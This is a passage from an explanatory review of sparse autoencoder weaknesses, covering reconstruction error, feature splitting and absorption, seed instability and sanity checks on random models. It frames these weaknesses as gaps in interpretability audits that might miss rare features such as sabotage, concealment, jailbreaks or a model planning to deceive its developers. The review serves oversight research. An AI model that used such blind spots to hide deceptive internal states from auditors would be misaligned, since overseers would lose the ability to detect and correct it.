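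Engels and colleagues tried to separate such causes by studying the errors directly. They used Gemma Scope and a similar collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and took about 247,000 activations from 300 texts. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 of these to predict the error vector from the original activation, then tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar calculation explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length.

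Errors this predictable are not random noise. The linear part suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn whole regions of activation space, and some of it may consist of features that a larger dictionary would pick up. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, this part shrank as dictionaries grew. The nonlinear part, which the map could not predict, stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance when the number of active latents was held fixed. In other layers, this share fell somewhat. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

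Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part. New SAEs trained on each part left 59 per cent of the nonlinear part and 54 per cent of the linear part unexplained, and the latents from the nonlinear part were somewhat harder to interpret. A slower, more thorough search for the right latents on each token reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but barely reduced the nonlinear part. This is moderate evidence that some of the error doesn't consist of linear features that a larger dictionary would capture. It doesn't settle whether that part is information the model uses or distortion that the SAE introduces.

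All these numbers describe SAEs from 2024, and later ones may do better. The closest figures for a newer commercial model come from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent can contribute to the output of several later layers as well as its own. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best error was 11.5 per cent. Transcoders reconstruct a different target from SAEs, so these figures do not show how much SAEs improved after Claude 3 Sonnet.

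Newer SAE designs have also pursued goals other than better reconstruction. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe Matryoshka SAEs as competitive with other designs on reconstruction. The main advantage of Matryoshka SAEs is that their general latents break up less often into narrow ones. Martin-Linares and Ling also note that larger SAEs reconstruct activations better but often do no better, or even worse, on practical tasks. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, found that reconstruction can level off while dictionaries from separate training runs are barely more alike than chance.

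### Why a rare signal can end up in the error

Training an SAE to minimise average squared error favours using latents for features that are common and strong. If a feature is present on a fraction *p* of tokens with strength *g*, and its direction is at right angles to everything else, learning it reduces the average squared error by *pg*². Learning a punctuation feature that has strength 2 and appears on one token in twenty reduces the error by 0.2. Learning a sabotage feature that has the same strength but appears on one token in a million reduces it by 0.000004, which is 50,000 times less.

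Engels and colleagues note that in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, whether an SAE had learned a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depended predictably on how often it occurred. A general sample of text may contain very few examples of a model planning to deceive its developers, so a latent for that would be among the last that training adds.

The reconstruction can also lose weak features, even if later layers depend on them. Suppose one feature has strength 0.1 and a later layer multiplies it by 50, while another has strength 2 and the layer multiplies it by 1. The weak feature contributes 5 to the result and the strong one 2. But missing the weak feature adds only 0.01 to the reconstruction loss, while missing the strong one adds 4. Explained variance doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses a direction.

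One remedy, proposed in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), is to train specialised SAEs for rare concepts. This can help when an auditor knows what kind of material to look at, but needing to know that gives up part of the main advantage of SAEs. Specialised SAEs don't eliminate the error either. In the paper's analysis of how a model classified people's professions from short biographies, some of the influence still came from error terms, the part of the model's activity that the SAEs had not captured.

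### Error terms in circuit analysis

A circuit analysis is meant to explain an answer as a chain of steps, with latents at one layer affecting latents at the next. If the SAE loses part of every activation, the chain has gaps. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) keeps the missing part in the diagram by treating the reconstruction error as one more component that can influence the answer. This component is an entire vector without a label, unlike a latent.

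"Sparse Feature Circuits" finds the components that matter by comparing two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each component, it estimates how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if that component took its value from the second input while the model otherwise ran on the first. It keeps the components with large effects, whether they are latents or reconstruction errors. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

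That success depended on the error terms. They made up only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors at other points in each layer did less harm. Explained variance therefore doesn't measure how much an explanation depends on the error terms.

An AI Safety Camp project, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, repeated this kind of analysis on Gemma 2 2B, with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". It again found that removing the residual-stream errors was especially destructive. Performance recovered when the researchers restored a small group of latents, which suggests the model needed the errors to compute those latents. Removing the errors may instead have hurt performance by producing activations unlike any the later layers normally receive. But putting the error from one sentence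 into another pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors seemed to carry information about the particular sentence. The results are preliminary and come from one grammatical task. A commenter suggested that the missing information might be weak and spread over several dimensions, in which case an SAE would need many latents to capture it, with little benefit.

The same difficulty arises in Anthropic's more elaborate circuit diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in every layer with transcoders, so small errors at one layer could grow at the next. The transcoder version of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy tokens did not raise the score.

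To study a single prompt, the researchers add the errors back. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the errors were added, so the match doesn't show that the explanation is right. Their diagrams have no arrows leading into an error term, so an auditor who traces an answer back to one has to stop there. In a representative example, the diagram scored 0.80 on a measure that gives partial credit for explained inputs and 0.61 on a stricter one that rewards complete explanations. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a diagram full of sensible labels increases that risk, particularly when the error terms are easy to overlook.

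### Can the latents be useful anyway?

Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that few people want the reconstruction for its own sake. Gao and colleagues call the latents, rather than the reconstructions, the important product of training. An SAE that loses a third of the variance may still contain an excellent latent for insecure code.

Marks and colleagues offer good evidence for this reply. They could destroy Pythia's ability to match verbs to subjects by removing only a few components of the circuit, even with every error term left in place. They also trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data, its answers matched the profession only 62 per cent of the time and gender 87 per cent of the time. A human reviewer then read the descriptions of the influential latents and removed those that seemed irrelevant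 to the profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, while agreement with gender fell to 54 per cent, close to guessing. Although the dictionary was incomplete, it contained the latents needed to correct the classifier.

Researchers looking for unknown problems will miss some leads because of reconstruction error, but the leads they do find are no less valuable. A large error can also be acceptable when they want to change a model's behaviour, except when the aim is to remove a concept. If the error contains another representation of the concept, deleting a latent leaves that copy intact, so researchers have to test whether the behaviour is gone.

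The reply also holds for detecting a known problem, because labelled examples can show how well a latent detects it, whatever the SAE's explained variance. But the loss is still a handicap when detecting, for example, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), because a detector that reads only latents has less information than a linear probe, which reads the whole activation, including what the SAE discards.

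The reply fails when an auditor wants to rule a problem out, because finding one useful latent doesn't show what the error contains. In the earlier example of 100 equal features, an error at 80 per cent explained variance is about four and a half times as long as any single feature, which is large enough to contain a dangerous one. A developer could keep the error at one layer from reaching later layers by making the model run permanently on the reconstruction. The auditor would still need to understand the latents, and GPT-4 run this way would have predicted text no better than a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

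## Do the same features appear when the autoencoder is larger or retrained?

If a model stores its concepts as a fixed set of directions, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same directions, and a larger SAE should find those and more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. Ruling out a problem with an SAE would require something close to a canonical set. The other uses require less, but an auditor who reports that no latent for deception fired would still want to know whether a second training run would have produced one that did.

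The latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend a good deal on the size of its dictionary, how many latents can be active at once, and its random initialization.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a latent in a small SAE can become several in a larger one. One of their SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

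This happens because SAEs are trained to activate few latents on each token. Suppose every mathematical text is about either algebra or geometry, and each of its activations is the sum of a "mathematics" direction and a more specific one. An SAE with room for only one mathematical latent will learn one for mathematics in general. With room for two, it can learn one for algebra and one for geometry, each including the mathematics direction, and reconstruct each activation with a single latent. A third latent for mathematics in general would raise L0 without improving the reconstruction, so the general latent disappears.

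In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues measured splitting by training classifiers that could use only a few latents. They counted a concept as split if allowing one more latent clearly improved the classifier. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one latent responded to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another to those that begin with a capital "L". Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

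Such a split is not obviously an error. Whether "begins with L" should be one latent or two depends on whether the question is about spelling or capitalisation, and Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split necessarily harmful, since both halves are easy to find. An auditor investigating insecure code might well prefer separate latents for buffer overflows and leaked passwords, because the two suggest different faults in the training data. Anyone who wants the general concept can treat it as present when any of the separate latents fires.

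Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that splitting hides the general concept the model may be using, and that it uses latents for variations of known concepts when they could have represented new ones. The second problem matters more to an auditor, who can read only a limited number of latents. The first is manageable if the pieces together cover the whole concept, but often they don't.

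### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent survives but develops exceptions. Take the token "short" and suppose that its activation consists of two features of strength 1 at right angles, "starts with S" and "short". An SAE can represent it with two latents, whose directions are *d*<sub>S</sub> and *d*<sub>short</sub>. It can also use a single latent for the pair, with the direction

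$$d_{\text{merged}}=\frac{d_{S}+d_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt2}$$

where dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of one. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly. The separate latents have an L0 of 2 and a summed strength of 1 + 1 = 2. The merged latent has an L0 of 1 and a strength of √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore has a lower loss after the merger, and a TopK SAE gains a free place that it can use to reconstruct something else.

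The SAE still needs a "starts with S" latent for "sun" and "sand", but this latent must not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would contain the S direction twice. The encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with *d*<sub>S</sub> − *d*<sub>short</sub>, which is 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", though a reader wouldn't guess the exception from the texts on which it fires.

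Training can reach this arrangement gradually. If a fraction *a* of the S direction has moved into the latent for "short", the summed strength is

$$(1-a)+\sqrt{1+a^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as *a* goes from 0 to 1. At every point along the way, a little more absorption lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues first confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only with another (the general one), the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, while the other two were unaffected. Absorption also occurred, more weakly, when the specific feature accompanied the general one 95 per cent of the time. The general latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

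To test real models, they gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and trained a linear probe to detect each first letter from the new word's activations. For each probe, they then picked the SAE latent with the most similar encoder direction. None of the SAEs performed as well as the probes. One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's positives that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches, and has a maximum of 1.) But this latent did not activate on "short", although both the probe and the model got the letter right.

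A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the activation. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the letter from a latent that a reader of the dictionary would have labelled "short".

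The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more frequent in wider or sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the letter latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. The method also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

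First letters are a harsh test in one respect, because "short" always begins with S, while few concepts that interest safety researchers form such a strict hierarchy. A scam email is usually deceptive, but a model may also represent scams when it is warning someone about them. The experiment with 95 per cent co-occurrence suggests that looser links weaken absorption without removing it. A general latent that fires weakly can still fall below an alarm threshold, so absorption is one source of missed detections.

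### Allowing too few latents, or too many

Researchers choose L0 without knowing how many features a typical token contains. They set it directly in a TopK SAE and through the penalty weight in the classic design. If they set it too low, the SAE has to merge features that often occur together. Suppose a token contains two unrelated features of strength 1 at right angles, and the SAE can use only one latent. A latent for either feature leaves a squared error of 1, while a merged latent leaves none. If the pair is common enough, training will produce the merged latent even though neither feature implies the other.

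When L0 is too high, more than one code can reconstruct an activation equally well. In the introduction's example of three directions 120 degrees apart, only the sparsity penalty separated the right code from the others. A TopK SAE that allows three active latents has no such penalty. Its reconstruction could be good even if its directions were wrong, as with Conjecture's artificial data.

The first-letter results fit this account. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. The cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. The researchers warn against treating these ranges as general rules, because the results also varied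 by letter. A setting that suits one concept may therefore be wrong for another in the same dictionary.

### Composition

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but an SAE can also reduce the number of active latents by combining independent features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active. The second dictionary has a latent for "blue square" but none for blue or for squares in general. Combining features takes a larger dictionary, and the gap grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, so combined latents fit more easily in a large SAE than in a small one.

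To see whether this happens in language models, they compared SAEs of different sizes using a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and also used two from Gemma Scope. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now contained it twice, so they replaced the smaller SAE's most similar latents with the new one. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the similarity between decoder directions to predict whether a latent would lower or raise the error.

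Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, which had 768 latents. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's average squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. As expected, then, the smaller SAE was missing some information. The larger SAE's other 879 latents represented roughly the same information as the smaller SAE's 768, so at this scale most of the extra latents captured new information and relatively few redescribed the old.

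Some latents in the larger SAEs, though, resembled several in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues followed this up by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. It split the one for the Android operating system into latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

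These decompositions are informative. A language model given descriptions of the pieces picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE, and replacing the pieces' directions with those latents' directions made the decomposition only slightly less accurate.

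However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions, so its pieces missed nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. A model may well have its own feature for Einstein, with a direction similar to those for scientists and Germans because they matter in similar contexts. Being able to split a direction into parts doesn't show that the model builds it from those parts. It is safer to conclude that a small dictionary leaves features out, a large one adds combinations of features, and no experiment has found a size that avoids both problems. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task. They studied only two language models and none of the very large SAEs that companies have trained.

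### Curved families

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction, but some families of related values don't fit that assumption. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which a cluster of SAE latents reconstructed the activations for the names of weekdays as a ring. The days lie in order around the ring, which occupies a plane in the activation space rather than a single direction.

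An SAE can describe a ring in two ways. It can use four latents, one for each direction along two axes, which reconstruct any point exactly but must be active two at a time for most points. Or it can place many latents around the ring and use only the nearest one for each point. For points spread evenly around a circle, seven evenly spaced latents leave about 6.4 per cent of the squared length unexplained, 14 leave 1.7 per cent and 28 leave 0.4 per cent. The error never reaches zero, so adding latents can always reduce it further. A reader of the dictionary would see a growing number of narrow latents and might not realise that they all describe the same ring.

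If curved families are common, a larger SAE may use its new latents to cover known curves more finely instead of finding new concepts. For a ring of strength 2 that is present on one token in a thousand, going from seven latents to 14 lowers the average squared error by about 0.00003 per added latent. That is roughly seven times the reduction from adding a latent for a concept of the same strength that appears on one token in a million. The gains then shrink quickly, and the next doubling reduces the error slightly less per latent than the rare concept would. So a single curve won't take up an unlimited number of latents, but thousands of curves could take up a large share before training reaches the rare concepts. The stitching result is mildly reassuring about very small dictionaries, but it doesn't settle whether this happens in dictionaries with millions of latents.

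The view that splitting is a gain in resolution also fits curved families best. A continuous quantity has no correct number of parts, and a finer division is more accurate. Someone using the dictionary would still need to be told which latents form the curve.

### Training again from a different start

Researchers choose an SAE's size and sparsity and can report both, but the random seed, which sets the initial weights, should not matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

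Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to match the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one in a way that maximizes their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

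Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. That share seemed to be levelling off above zero as the number of seeds grew, so an auditor who trained several SAEs and pooled the results would keep finding latents that a single run had missed, with no point at which to stop.

Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, although on average language models described them less accurately than the shared ones. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of whether the description predicts where the latent fires. The latent it was matched with in the second SAE had an unrelated description, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

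Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported more than 90 per cent agreement. Agreement doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so two SAEs can easily learn the same faulty latent. Agreement can also result from how the SAEs were trained. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may explain why latents from neighbouring layers had seemed to match so well.

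The loss has many local minima, and different starting points lead to different ones. SAEs at two of these minima can reconstruct the same activations with latents that look unrelated. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane, but no latent in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the second, so the matching procedure would count all six as unshared.

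Recent work suggests that much of the instability may be of this kind. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent would have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. On artificial data, runs with different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different latents.

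This makes the 30 and 42 per cent figures less alarming, since the SAEs have more in common than a latent-by-latent count shows. But the instability still matters to auditors, because they read individual latents rather than subspaces. Unstable latents also tend to be rare, which is a problem because the behaviour that safety researchers most want to catch is rare too. A latent with a small average effect on prediction may still have a large effect on the few tokens where it matters.

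### Four attempts at repair

Researchers have proposed several designs to make latents more reliable. They mostly measure reductions in absorption with the first-letter task or tests derived from it, so a better score means that spelling latents have fewer exceptions. Expecting the same improvement in a latent for deception is an extrapolation.

Matryoshka SAEs target absorption directly by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct each activation alone before the rest are used. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. On the token "short", the first group's squared error is 2 if the S latent stays silent and 1 if it fires. The later latent can't reduce this error because the first group's reconstruction doesn't include it. Training therefore penalizes a general latent for staying silent, at least when it is in an earlier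 group than the specific one. Two latents in the same group can still absorb or duplicate each other.

Martin-Linares and Ling report that on SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, Matryoshka designs had much less absorption, splitting and composition than the alternatives. Jin and colleagues also found that Matryoshka designs had the lowest absorption and splitting of those compared, but in their experiments only the Matryoshka reconstructions made the model's predictions worse. This drawback may depend on the details of training, since Matryoshka reconstruction was reported as competitive in other comparisons.

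*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the network. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only when its parent does. Absorption is driven by the fact that firing "short" without "starts with S" uses fewer active latents. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", this is no longer possible, because turning off the parent also turns off the child. During training, the method periodically reassigns children that never fire to other parents.

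Their study also showed that unrelated latents can easily be mistaken for a hierarchy. Researchers had usually called one latent the parent of another if it was nearly always active whenever the other was. By that rule, a latent for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning" had a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", only because the parent fired weakly on political text. Cao and colleagues therefore also required the parent's direction to help represent the child's concept. Tree SAEs produced far more pairs that passed both tests than other designs did.

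On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction. They also had many dead latents, which the researchers attribute to the rigid tree structure. Limiting each latent to one parent is also a strong assumption. For example, a latent for Einstein could go under "scientist" or "German", but not both.

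Cross-sample consistency regularisation, the method of Jin and colleagues, keeps the usual design and adds a penalty computed over many tokens together. In a batch of ten tokens that all begin with S, one of which is "short", the summed strengths are 10 + 1 = 11 with separate latents and 9 + 1.41 = 10.41 with absorption, so the ordinary penalty favours absorption. The new penalty squares each latent's strengths across the batch, adds them up and takes the square root, then sums the results over latents. This gives √10 + √1, or 4.16, for separate latents and √9 + √2, or 4.41, for absorption, so the new penalty favours separate latents.

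It reverses in this example because the general feature appears alone more often than with the specific one. The corresponding condition held for 88 per cent of the 4,555 absorption pairs the researchers checked in their own SAEs. They apply the penalty only to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and weight it by the squared similarity of the two directions, to avoid forcing unrelated latents together. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 65,536 latents, the method reduced absorption and splitting without harming reconstruction, but Matryoshka training reduced them further. The method also helped on two models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that it may interfere with distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Neighbouring days of the week on a ring would be an example, since each of seven evenly spaced directions has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with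 the directions next to it.

Martin-Linares and Ling designed attribution-guided distillation to recover the same latents after retraining. They train a Matryoshka SAE, estimate how much each latent in its most general group contributes to the model's predictions, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total estimated contribution. They then freeze the encoder directions of that set, reset everything else and train again. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents had survived the last two selections.

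Part of this consistency is built in, because a frozen direction can't change. As a control, the researchers froze random directions instead. The activity of those latents fell towards zero during training, while the SAE kept using the distilled ones, so the selection had found directions that remained useful. SAEs built around the 197 latents also did better on absorption, but language models described their latents much less accurately at the lowest sparsity settings. The choice of L0 also mattered. Few latents carried over from round to round when 20 to 80 could be active on a token, many did at 160 and 320, and training could break down at 640.

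Even a frozen latent may fire on different tokens after retraining, because its threshold is relearned. The selection rule also favours common features. It scores each latent by the 99th percentile of its contribution across a sample of tokens, so a latent active on fewer than 1% of those tokens scores zero. The core kept through retraining therefore consists of frequently used latents, and a latent for sabotage would almost certainly not be among them.

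## Would the usual scores reveal an autoencoder that had learned little?

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model to check an SAE's latents against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. These measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how well another model can describe its latents, how well a few latents identify a known concept, and how cleanly editing latents changes the model's answers. A high score is evidence of learning only if an SAE that had learned little would score much lower. Researchers can test this by spoiling either the language model or the SAE and seeing whether the scores fall.

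### Autoencoders for untrained models

The shuffled-weights check by Bricken and colleagues suggested that latents reflect what a model has learned. A larger test by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) was less reassuring. The first version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Transformers are the kind of network that today's language models use.

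They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized or untrained versions of these models. In some versions, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They also used Pythia from before its first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, replacing a token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared.

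A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. Using only each description, it then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones and well above those for the control. Explained variance followed broadly the same pattern. A good average score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

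One likely reason is that text itself has sparse structure, and a random network preserves it. If the input is a sparse sum of features, *x = Dz*, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*. The same features are active, only in new directions, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but they didn't settle which effect matters more.

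So it was not an error when one SAE found a latent for the word "papers" in an untrained Pythia, but people can misread such a latent. Its description mentioned academic papers, court documents, research and education, although the latent fired only on the word itself in each of its top examples. Someone who read the description might think the untrained model contained information about universities.

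Heap and colleagues suspected that the trained models had more abstract latents, and they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, while in the random models it was lower and did not rise in the same way. A later version of the paper compares entropy with interpretability for individual latents in the largest Pythia. In the random models, latents that fired on many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many tokens and still had good descriptions.

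Heap and colleagues also changed their conclusions. In the first version, they suggested that SAEs "provide limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". In the later version, they focus more on the scores and argue that averages obscure a real difference between trained and random models. This difference matters for safety because a latent that detects concealment would have to activate on many different wordings of it. A dictionary could have a high average score because of its thousands of single-word latents, yet contain no latent of this kind.

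### Features known in advance

Artificial data allow a direct check, because researchers choose the features themselves. The first of two experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had exactly the right size and sparsity, which nobody can guarantee on a real model. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

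When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the problem could be solved. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200), yet each explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When an SAE has 32 times as many latents as dimensions, some combination of 20 latents can come fairly close to almost any activation, even if their individual directions are wrong.

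In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can easily score well here while missing most features, because the most common 8 per cent account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity and the rarest half for less than 1 per cent.

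These recovery rates shouldn't be applied directly to real SAEs. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in language, and 20 active at once is a lot for 100 dimensions. The dot product of two random directions in that space is typically about 0.1, so 19 other active features of strength 1 produce interference of about 0.1 × √19, or 0.44. A similar calculation for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B gives about 0.26.

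*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less artificial test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Most features belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a more general one, such as "dog", is also active. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

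Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, although their reconstructions were comparatively poor. As detectors of the features they matched best, their latents had an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by how well each fits what is still missing from the reconstruction, had the best reconstructions but were poor at recovering features. Choosing between designs by explained variance would therefore have led to the wrong choice. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance and recovered the features less well.

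Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs are unlikely to succeed on language models if they fail when every feature really is a direction. But they and Korznikov and colleagues disagree about which designs fail. When Korznikov's group ran its own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so it is too early to recommend either design on this evidence.

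### Autoencoders with random parts

In their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Alongside ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents, they trained three kinds that they prevented from learning properly. The first kind had fixed, random decoder directions, so only the encoder could adapt. The second had fixed, random encoder directions and could learn only its decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire. In the third, the decoder directions started at random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

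In the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each SAE and then predicted which of 100 passages activated each one. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90, and the one with a nearly frozen decoder scored 0.88. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7.

The other tests don't depend on written descriptions. Sparse probing selects the one or few latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on those alone. Causal editing uses RAVEL. For example, researchers might copy some latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone. The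 table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Decoder nearly frozen | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

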